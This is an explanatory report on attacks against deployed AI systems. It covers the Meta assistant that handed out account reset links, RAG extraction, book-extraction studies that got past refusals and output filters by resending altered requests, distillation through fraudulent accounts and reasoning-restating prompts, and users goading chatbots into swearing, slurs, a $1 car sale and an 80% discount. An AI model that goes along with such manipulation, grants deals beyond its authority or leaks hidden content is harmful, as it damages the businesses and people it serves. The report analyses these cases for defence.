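Tools that change things need the same check on each action. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model may call, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are allowed. Unless the developer adds that check, a refund tool may accept any correctly formatted amount and recipient. Mellafe Zuvic focuses on instructions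 planted in documents, but the missing check matters just as much when a customer directly asks for a forbidden refund.

His remedy is a gate that compares each call with limits the operator has set outside the model's reach. It blocked all 48 unauthorised calls in a fixed test suite. Ordinary code can enforce a rule without exception, but only if the programmer has written the rule correctly. An earlier version of the gate let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", which a simple comparison with the maximum did not catch.

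### Meta's account recovery assistant

In spring 2026 a mistake of this kind exposed thousands of Instagram accounts. Meta had given an AI support assistant the ability to help locked-out users by, among other things, sending them password reset links. Hackers asked it for links to other people's accounts and supplied their own email addresses. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* first reported the method, which hackers were sharing on Telegram, and connected it with takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, Sephora and a senior Space Force official.

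Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, blames a bug in a "separate code path" that failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Meta wrote that the AI tool itself "functioned as intended". Anyone who received a link could reset the password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. They could then see private messages, dates of birth and contact details, although Meta did not know what the intruders had read.

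According to Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach affected 20,225 people and began on 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. Meta disabled the assistant that day, cancelled the outstanding links and made affected users authenticate again. A spokesman then said the company had fixed the issue, but the next day more users reported losing their accounts, and people in the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

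This was an account takeover, and the assistant didn't read out anyone's records, but the cause was the same as in Ana's case. The system had broad rights and no working check on who was asking. Meta's defence of the AI tool is plausible. A model better at resisting persuasion would not have helped much, because the assistant was meant to handle requests for reset links.

### When every user may read but none may copy

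Permission checks can't stop a user from collecting documents that the user is allowed to read. A medical publisher might let a model draw on any article to answer any subscriber's question, yet not want one subscriber to copy the whole library. In other cases, the company has put private text into a store that every user can search.

Someone copying such a store has to steer the search towards documents not yet seen and then get the model to reproduce them. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates both steps. It uses language models to refine its requests, and alternates between looking for new groups of documents and exploring around those it has found. The researchers built test assistants on two collections, emails from the energy company Enron and patients' questions to doctors.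 With no prior knowledge of the documents or the model behind the assistant, they extracted 35 percent of the data from an assistant running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier attacks had extracted nothing from it.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, describe four common defences:

- The search returns only passages that closely match the question.
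- The system prompt forbids the model to reveal raw or private text.
- The model summarises what it has read instead of quoting it.
- A classifier rejects suspicious questions before the search begins.

The matching threshold works against odd, random-looking queries, but natural questions on the right subject pass it. He and colleagues found that thresholds reduced extraction but did not stop it, and made the assistant less useful. Summaries protect a publisher's wording better than a patient's privacy, since a summary can still name the illness. None of these measures makes it safe to put one customer's private documents into a store that all customers can search.

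### Why models memorise

A model can also reveal text it memorised in training, which the product never looked up. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make each next token of the training text more probable. A passage that appears once usually has a small effect, but a software licence or a famous novel may appear thousands of times, whole or in quotations, and each copy pushes the weights in the same direction. Eventually, given the opening words, the model predicts each following word of the passage with near certainty. Larger models memorise more because they have more capacity to store particular sequences along with general patterns.

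Models can memorise text that isn't repeated in their training data. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that they disproportionately memorise rare or unusually formatted text, including email addresses and phone numbers. A low average rate of memorisation can therefore hide a serious risk to a few people.

To test for memorised text, researchers need to know what the model saw. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and check whether it produces the other 50 (about 37 words) exactly. If a fluent model had an even chance of choosing each token correctly, it would match a given 50-token passage by luck about once in 10¹⁵ attempts,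 compared with about once in 128 for a five-word phrase of seven tokens.

That difference is central to a dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026). The study fine-tuned (further trained) three models on novels by one author, then gave them plot summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning. It reported that the output covered up to 85–90 percent of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any match of five consecutive words, pooled over 100 outputs for every excerpt. The summaries could also leak the book's wording, although the study discarded phrases that appeared in both. It also ran no control on a book the models could not have seen. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some hundreds of words long, are genuine. These matches are therefore good evidence that the models had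 memorised some of the text, but the high percentages are poor evidence of how much.

### From ChatGPT in 2023 to whole books

Conversational training makes the standard test less useful, because a chatbot given half a paragraph tends to comment on it instead of continuing it. In 2023 Nasr and co-authors got around this for ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word indefinitely. After a while it began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. They compared the output with a large collection of web text that probably overlapped with that data, counting only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest slightly over 4,000 characters.

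In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen whole books, eleven of them in copyright, from four commercial models. They gave each model the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent those two randomly altered versions of the request, up to 10,000 per book, until one worked. Once a model complied, they kept asking it to continue without supplying any more of the book's text.

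Software then compared the result with the original. It joined exact matches separated by at most two words and dropped anything shorter than 20 words, then joined the remainder across gaps of up to ten words and kept only passages with at least 100 matching words. The score is

share recovered = m / |B|

where m is the number of matching words in those passages and |B| is the length of the book in words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

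| Model | Altered requests before one worked | Share recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Each row shows a single run, and settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced over 94 percent of four books, two of them in copyright. Most other attempts recovered far less, typically under 10 percent of the book. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and no model could continue even its opening.

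The 4 percent extracted from GPT-4.1 is still about 3,200 words, and extraction stopped there because the model refused to go past the first chapter. That refusal doesn't show that the rest was missing from its weights, and the researchers noticed that GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later granted an identical one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the findings when the researchers disclosed them, but three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

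These results matter more in copyright cases than as a way to pirate books, because few people would pay $120 and send hundreds of requests for an imperfect copy of a novel they could buy. In two American cases that the developers largely won, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial copying in the models' output. In a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court found that both a model's output and the memorised text inside it can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

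An attacker who wants personal data has a harder task than these experiments suggest. The researchers had the books and could check every word, but someone who gets a stranger's phone number from a model can't tell from the answer whether the model memorised it or made it up.

### Removing the memorised text, or hiding it

Removing duplicates from the training data addresses the main cause of memorisation. Software looks for long sequences that recur and keeps one copy. Lee and co-authors reported in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often, with no loss of quality. Deduplication also saves computing time, so there is little reason not to do it. But software that looks for repeated documents can miss a passage quoted on thousands of otherwise different pages, and deduplication does not remove a secret that appears only once.

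*Differential privacy* gives a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the model. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of models that training might produce,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Apart from these exceptions, adding a record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11 percent when ε = 0.1, and by at most a factor of 7.4 when ε = 2. Developers enforce these limits by capping each example's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

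The noise also makes it harder for the model to learn what it is supposed to. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025, with ε of at most 2. The company found no memorised text in 50-token tests, but estimated that such private models perform about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Few companies would accept that performance in a general assistant, though it may be tolerable for a narrow task with sensitive data.

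The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than everything about a person. If a phone number appears in ten records, the exponent in the bound grows from ε to 10ε. With ε = 2, the permitted factor is then about 485 million, which offers no practical protection. Differential privacy therefore works best on deduplicated training data.

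A filter that blocks verbatim output compares each answer with a list of protected text. Ahmed and colleagues met such a filter in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to documentation about reciting copyrighted material. They got past it by changing their settings and requests. This kind of filter can still prevent accidental copying by ordinary users, and a provider can add it without retraining the model. But it may block legitimate quotations, and it will miss translations and paraphrases, as the five-word filter for system prompts did. Filtering private data is harder still, because the company would have to keep a list of the very secrets it wants to protect.

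Keeping sensitive data out of training is the most dependable remedy, since a model can't memorise text it wasn't trained on. This is hard to do thoroughly with text from the open web, because software that searches for names and numbers will miss some, and deleting a record after training doesn't remove it from the weights. A company deploying a model can more easily keep its own support conversations out of training. If it leaves them in a database, it can check each customer's permissions before passing any of them to the model, whereas training on them would let every customer query weights that may have memorised them.

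## Copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers

A competitor is usually more interested in a model's abilities than in the training text it has memorised, and can copy some of those abilities without access to the weights by sending the model a large number of tasks and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. The model that answers is the *teacher*, and the model trained on the answers is the *student*.

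### From a list of tasks to a trained student

Suppose a company wants its own model to get better at repairing faulty programs. It first chooses the tasks, perhaps 100,000 pieces of broken code from public projects. This choice largely determines which skills the student learns. The company then sends each task to the teacher, often several times, and stores the answers. It runs each repaired program against its tests and discards failures, duplicates and refusals. For tasks without such tests, such as writing essays, it might ask a strong model to judge the answers. Finally, it trains the student on the remaining pairs of tasks and answers.

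The training can aim to match either the teacher's text or the teacher's probabilities. Let yₜ be the token the teacher wrote at position t, and let cₜ be everything before it, meaning the task and the answer so far. The teacher gives each possible next token v a probability p(v | cₜ), and the student gives it q(v | cₜ). To match the text, the company adjusts the student's weights to minimise

L_text = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

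which falls as the student gives more probability to each token the teacher wrote. To match the probabilities, it minimises

L_prob = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) · log [ p(v | cₜ) / q(v | cₜ) ]

which reaches zero only when the student gives every possible token the same probability as the teacher does.

At some point in a repair, the teacher might give "return" a probability of 60 percent and "raise" 30 percent. A single answer might contain only "return", so the student would not learn that "raise" was a sensible alternative. The probabilities show this at once, while text can show it only if the company collects many answers to the same task. Averaged over enough answers, L_text and L_prob differ by an amount that does not depend on the student, so both push the student in the same direction, though text requires more data.

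A commercial API returns text, so outsiders normally have to use L_text. Some APIs also return the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens, but L_prob needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 numbers at each position. Only someone who can run the teacher can get all of these probabilities, such as its developer or anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights.

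### Why reasoning traces and grades are worth more than answers

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, explains that developers can use a strong model at several points in training. They can have it write new examples, clean existing data, show its reasoning or grade another model's work.

If a student model is trained only on the final answer to a hard maths problem, such as 42, its target is one or two tokens long and contains nothing about how to reach that answer. A reasoning trace of 2,000 tokens shows which approach the teacher model tried, where it went wrong and how it checked the result, so the student can learn to work the same way on other problems. Many American providers hide their models' traces for this reason.

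Grades are used in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a problem itself and training makes successful attempts more likely. A simple program can check a sum, but some tasks take a very capable model to judge. CNAS gives the example of moving an entire codebase to another programming language with every feature intact. Grades also give feedback on the student's own mistakes, many of which the teacher would never make and so would never show how to correct. A student that learns from grades can also find solutions the teacher would not have written, which imitation alone does little to encourage.

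### Licensed and illicit copying

The training procedure is the same whether or not the teacher model's owner consents. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. CNAS notes that OpenAI has sold business customers tools for distilling its models, and DeepSeek's licence for its R1 model explicitly lets others distil it.

It is less clear whether a company misuses Claude or GPT when it signs up under its own name and trains a rival model on the answers. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI writes that the terms of these services generally forbid using them to build competing models, but that providers have rarely enforced this. His institute trained its Olmo models partly on the outputs of closed models. Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because he thinks the abuse is in how some companies get access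 and extract what the provider meant to hide. He would call that jailbreaking or abuse.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation. CNAS uses a narrower definition that covers only copying for a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction. It would exclude an American company that used fake accounts to copy an American rival's model. Anthropic's definition is more useful here because it depends on what the copier did.

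### The campaigns against Claude

Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies could not have bought it openly. The September report accused seven developers and gave much larger totals. The daily averages below are each September total divided by the number of days it covers.

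| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
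| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | | |

DeepSeek's September total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The totals also combine different activities. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. According to Anthropic, data vendors sold SenseTime transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which a count of SenseTime's own requests would miss.

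The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek had only 150,000 in the February report, compared with MiniMax's 13 million, but they included tasks in which Claude graded answers against a rubric, for use in reinforcement learning. Others asked Claude for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted for training its models to avoid censored subjects. MiniMax concentrated on programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

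Between these two reports, in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba through almost 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story. The September count starts in May, so the two periods overlap by about five weeks, and adding the totals could count some exchanges twice.

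Both figures can be right. The June count averages 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all 28.8 million took place in the period covered by both counts, at least 122 million would remain for the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, which is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day in the September report. Alibaba's use may therefore have more than tripled after the letter. But Anthropic may have found earlier traffic that it had not yet linked to Alibaba in June, in which case the increase was smaller.

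### Customers who got Claude without knowing it

Realistic tasks are difficult to choose, but a company with its own chatbot can use its customers' requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. It also saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same with selected customers who reached its models through outside programming tools. Xiaomi sent its customers' saved conversations to Claude to produce training data, but did not show the customers Claude's answers.

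The forwarded requests contained customers' private material. An engineer working on a system for a large Chinese state-owned company had given Kimi internal code and working credentials from several Chinese firms. Another Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek relayed credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot had told its customers that it might forward their requests, and says DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware that their requests were being forwarded.

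If the allegation is true, Kimi's quality is also harder to judge, because anyone who tested the online service in that period may have been testing Claude. 林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours.

### How firm the attribution is

In February, Anthropic wrote that it had identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure they used, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with its product plans. Errors in such specific claims would embarrass Anthropic, but it did not publish the logs behind them,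 so outsiders cannot check them.

The request counts for each developer are less certain than the identities of the developers involved. Several developers used the same access resellers, and some accounts in a pool that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Because an account in such a pool does not identify the company behind each request, Anthropic would have to sort the traffic by its content or metadata, and it has not published an error rate for doing so.

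Other providers have also reported some evidence of this kind of copying. CNAS cites a Google report of a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to collect a model's reasoning traces, though Google did not say who ran it. OpenAI has accused Chinese developers of copying its models in this way.

### The American government's advisory

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusations so far in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's second report. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

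Some of the advisory's claims conflict with the models' release dates. The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the listed models, Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. None of these can have contributed to the original R1, and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the advisory gives.

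A more generous reading is that "R1 and V3" includes the updates DeepSeek released under those names later in 2025. That would explain several of the listed models, but not the stated period. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out before R1, so DeepSeek could still have distilled them despite the errors in the list. But because of those errors, the list is not evidence of how the original R1 was trained. The advisory's list for Moonshot is odd for a different reason: it includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone download the model and build on it.

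The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made a similar claim that month. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Moonshot's Randy Xia mocked the claim, saying that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have given Moonshot fifteen days to research, distil, train and release a frontier model.

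Xia's timeline is too short. Anthropic disabled Fable worldwide after American restrictions of 12 June, AsiaOne reported, so the model must have been available before then. A few weeks of access would not be enough to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but a developer can add distilled data in the last stage of training. Still, Anthropic's September report does not support the agencies' claim. Only one distillation case in the report involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. In that case, Zhipu tried to distill Fable but gave up.

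### What the accused have answered

Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory. Alibaba had not immediately answered Reuters in June either. Moonshot did reply to the earlier claims about K3. 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told reporters in July that K3 improved mainly through original architecture, not by distilling existing models. Outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence, Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

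The Chinese government rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations. She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The commerce ministry went further and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. It called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the same newspaper.

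Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, observed that the ministry had not answered the allegations about particular firms and models and that, as far as anyone knew, the companies had not either. Chen and Li complained that the advisory had offered no evidence. Both criticisms are fair. A company can hardly rebut logs it has not seen, but Moonshot knows whether it forwarded its customers' requests and could say so.

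### How much the copied answers help

The amount of data is large by the standards of fine-tuning. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the whole supervised fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1 contained 6.4 billion, and CNAS argues that even a third of Lambert's total would be orders of magnitude larger.

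The three shares were not equal. DeepSeek had about 1 percent of the exchanges. At the 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert's figures imply, that comes to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's set. Even an equal third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's set, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The comparison works much better for MiniMax, and it would also work for DeepSeek's much larger July campaign if those exchanges were of similar length.

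The volume of answers collected does not show how much the student model improved. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that nobody outside these companies has the models or the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could be because they copied programming skills or because their developers put more effort into programming.

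CNAS falls back on the argument that distillation would be a remarkable strategic mistake if it did not help the companies doing it. That is good evidence that the companies expect a benefit, and MiniMax's rapid switch to a new model also suggests this. But the benefit may be modest, since collecting answers costs much less than training a frontier model and could be worthwhile even for a small gain. CNAS also cites limited tests by Epoch AI in which distillation meaningfully improved scores on specific benchmarks. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that in its own research fewer exchanges than these companies collected could produce significant gains, and that a student could become better at dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges hardly mentioned them.

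李 reports, however, that Dean Ball of OpenAI conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance, even as he attacked its release with open weights. Lambert adds that modern training has so many stages that it is often hard to tell what a model gained from any one teacher model. He also relays a suggestion by the investor Kevin Xu that dependence on distillation may even help American companies, because developers who always copy the leader never learn to overtake it.

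Distillation very probably gave these companies models that were better at the targeted skills sooner than they would otherwise have had them. Showing that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy, as the agencies claim, would require evidence about everything else the companies do. Because the advisory is confused about dates, there is little reason to accept that claim without such evidence.

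### The charge of hypocrisy

American developers trained their own models on enormous amounts of text whose authors never gave permission. Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly all of a copyrighted novel from an Anthropic model, which shows that models sometimes retain the text itself. Training without permission makes it awkward for a developer to object when others learn from its model's text without consent.

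American companies also distil. 林 reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court if his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk said that AI companies generally distil one another. Asked if that meant yes, he answered, "Partly." China's commerce ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

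These examples are not equally strong evidence of a double standard. A company that distils its own model wrongs nobody, and an American company that distils R1 is doing what DeepSeek's licence allows. The xAI case is stronger evidence, because OpenAI had given no such permission and the American advisory covers only Chinese companies. But Musk did not describe using stolen payment cards or false identities, and nobody has alleged that xAI sent its customers' passwords to OpenAI.

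The charge therefore weakens the claim that a model's answers are the provider's property, but it does much less to excuse fraud. A novelist whose book Anthropic used to train Claude without permission may reasonably feel that the company has little standing to complain about copying. The people whose payment cards and API keys were stolen to obtain access have a complaint regardless of how Anthropic trained its model.

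### Making answers less useful to a student

A provider can make its answers harder to learn from even if it doesn't know who is asking. For example, it can withhold token probabilities, which leaves a copier with only the text. But honest customers then lose a convenient measure of how certain the model was, and can't run safety checks that use those probabilities.

Providers can also hide the reasoning trace. Anthropic replaces Claude's with a summary that a person can follow but that omits many of the steps a student model would learn from. The API keeps the full reasoning encrypted so that Claude can still use it later in the conversation. Companies have got around such measures by finding requests that lead Claude to restate its hidden reasoning in a visible answer. One company tried over twelve thousand candidate requests, then made large-scale use of the few that worked.

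With Fable 5.1, Anthropic responded by preventing new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. This also restricts honest developers, who sometimes edit that material to shorten a long conversation or add a tool halfway through. Hidden reasoning is a problem for developers more generally, because they cannot read the full reasoning behind an assistant's strange decision, though the provider usually still charges for those tokens.

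Hiding the trace also doesn't prevent several kinds of copying. A customer who asks for a program has to receive it, and someone who asks Claude to grade an essay has to receive the grade, which can be a single number with nothing to summarise. Refusing certain tasks works better in a narrow field. Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's cyber skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled its results, but then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

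The agencies also recommend a more aggressive measure: subtly altering answers when a provider suspects distillation. A student model trained on slightly wrong code would learn to write slightly wrong code. But according to the advisory, Chinese companies already have quality checks designed to detect such measures. They can run code against tests and compare answers from several models. Altered answers would therefore do the most harm where they are hard to check, and honest customers who received them would have the same difficulty checking them.

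Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a classifier catches 95 percent of distillers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest accounts. If the provider gave worse answers to every flagged account, then out of 100,000 accounts it would affect 95 distillers and 999 honest customers. Those customers may never find out that their answers are subtly faulty, whereas customers whose accounts are closed can appeal. In February, Anthropic said it was developing measures that would not degrade the service for legitimate customers. Altering answers would meet that standard only with an extremely low false positive rate.

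A developer that correctly suspects copying could still hurt the wrong person by putting small errors into its answers. If Anthropic had done this with the requests that Moonshot relayed, some of the errors would have reached people who didn't know about the arrangement, including the engineer building software for a state-owned company with what looked like Kimi.

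## Making a company's assistant say damaging things

*Off-brand content* is output that a company would not want published under its name, even if it is legal and harmless. A single such answer can embarrass the company.

### Why a narrow assistant keeps its other abilities

Instructions in a system prompt make some answers less likely, but they don't remove the model's ability to give them. A shop's assistant that has been told to discuss only shoes has the same weights as a general chatbot, and so the same knowledge of poetry, politics, swear words and rival shops. The model has also learned to write things like a rude poem about a late parcel, which would be a reasonable request in most other products.

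The provider's safety training helps little here. It covers content that would be harmful almost anywhere, such as instructions for making weapons, but only the deploying company knows which otherwise harmless statements would damage it. A provider can't train a model never to criticise a delivery firm or recommend its competitor, because a consumer magazine's assistant might need to do both.

Some off-brand content only makes the company look foolish, such as when its assistant swears at a customer or writes a poem about how bad the service is. Hateful or political statements can also hurt people who never used the product. If the assistant makes a false promise, someone may demand that the company keep it. Praise of competitors is the mildest kind of off-brand content, and a customer may prompt it by sincerely asking who delivers faster.

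### From Tay to DPD

Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager, on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist and pro-Nazi remarks, partly by having it repeat their words, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Tay predated today's large language models, but it showed that some people will try to make a new chatbot say offensive things.

In December 2023 a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website got its assistant to agree with anything a customer proposed, then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe. The assistant accepted. Other visitors used it as a free general chatbot. Cut the SaaS's *Chatbot Case Study* reports that Fullpath, which supplied the assistant, said it had resisted most of 3,000 attempts to "hack" it. Even a 1 percent success rate across that many attempts would have produced 30 embarrassing answers.

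The following month Ashley Beauchamp, a London pianist, grew frustrated with the support assistant of the delivery company DPD. He got it to swear, to write a poem about its uselessness and to call DPD the "worst delivery firm in the world". The chatbot also recommended better delivery firms when he asked, according to TechRadar's *A customer managed to get the DPD AI chatbot to swear*. His screenshots had 1.3 million views when Time reported the story. DPD disabled the chatbot, Blaze Media reported.

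A screenshot can show the assistant's answer next to the company's logo while leaving out everything the user typed beforehand. The company can change how the assistant responds in future, but it can't withdraw screenshots that people have already shared.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

On 16 May 2025 Epic Games updated its online game Fortnite with a Darth Vader who talks with players. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote his lines, and software trained on James Earl Jones's voice spoke them, with the agreement of the late actor's family. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that the update went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time. By 8:30 people were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while asking what he ate, and he repeated the swear word as he scolded her for it. Forty minutes later another user posted a clip of Vader using a homophobic slur,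 after a player apparently asked about slang in which the same word has an innocent meaning.

At 11:19 Epic announced that it had changed the game to stop the swearing. GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* reports that Epic told a reporter it had done so within 30 minutes of the incident. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reports that Epic also made a separate change so that Vader would not answer the slang question that way again. An actors' union also filed a complaint, but it was about the use of AI to play the part.

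In one clip Vader objected to a word by quoting it, and in the other he answered a question about vocabulary, so neither required him to argue for anything offensive. A list of banned words would have caught both, since it ignores meaning. It would miss another trick that PC Gamer mentions, in which players used a name that looks ordinary but sounds obscene when spoken aloud, because the filter checks the text before the voice software speaks it.

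### An 80 percent discount

In February 2026 the owner of a small British online shop asked for legal advice on Reddit after a customer talked his site's chatbot into an 80 percent discount, according to dev.ua. The chatbot helped visitors navigate the site and could record orders and contact details. It first agreed to 25 percent off, and the customer kept negotiating. The conversation took about an hour and ended with the chatbot producing a coupon code.

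Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a shop whose chatbot wrote a coupon code that the checkout did not recognise. The customer placed an order of more than £8,000 anyway, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments field. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code was invalid, and the customer threatened to sue. The only source is the owner's anonymous post, so the details may be wrong, but the sequence is believable.

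### Was Grok manipulated or misconfigured?

xAI's Grok answers people in public on the social network X, so its worst replies need no screenshot to spread. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk, who owns xAI, at first pointed to users, saying Grok had been too compliant and too eager to be manipulated. The company's apology a few days later blamed its own update. Deprecated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said the code was active for 16 hours.

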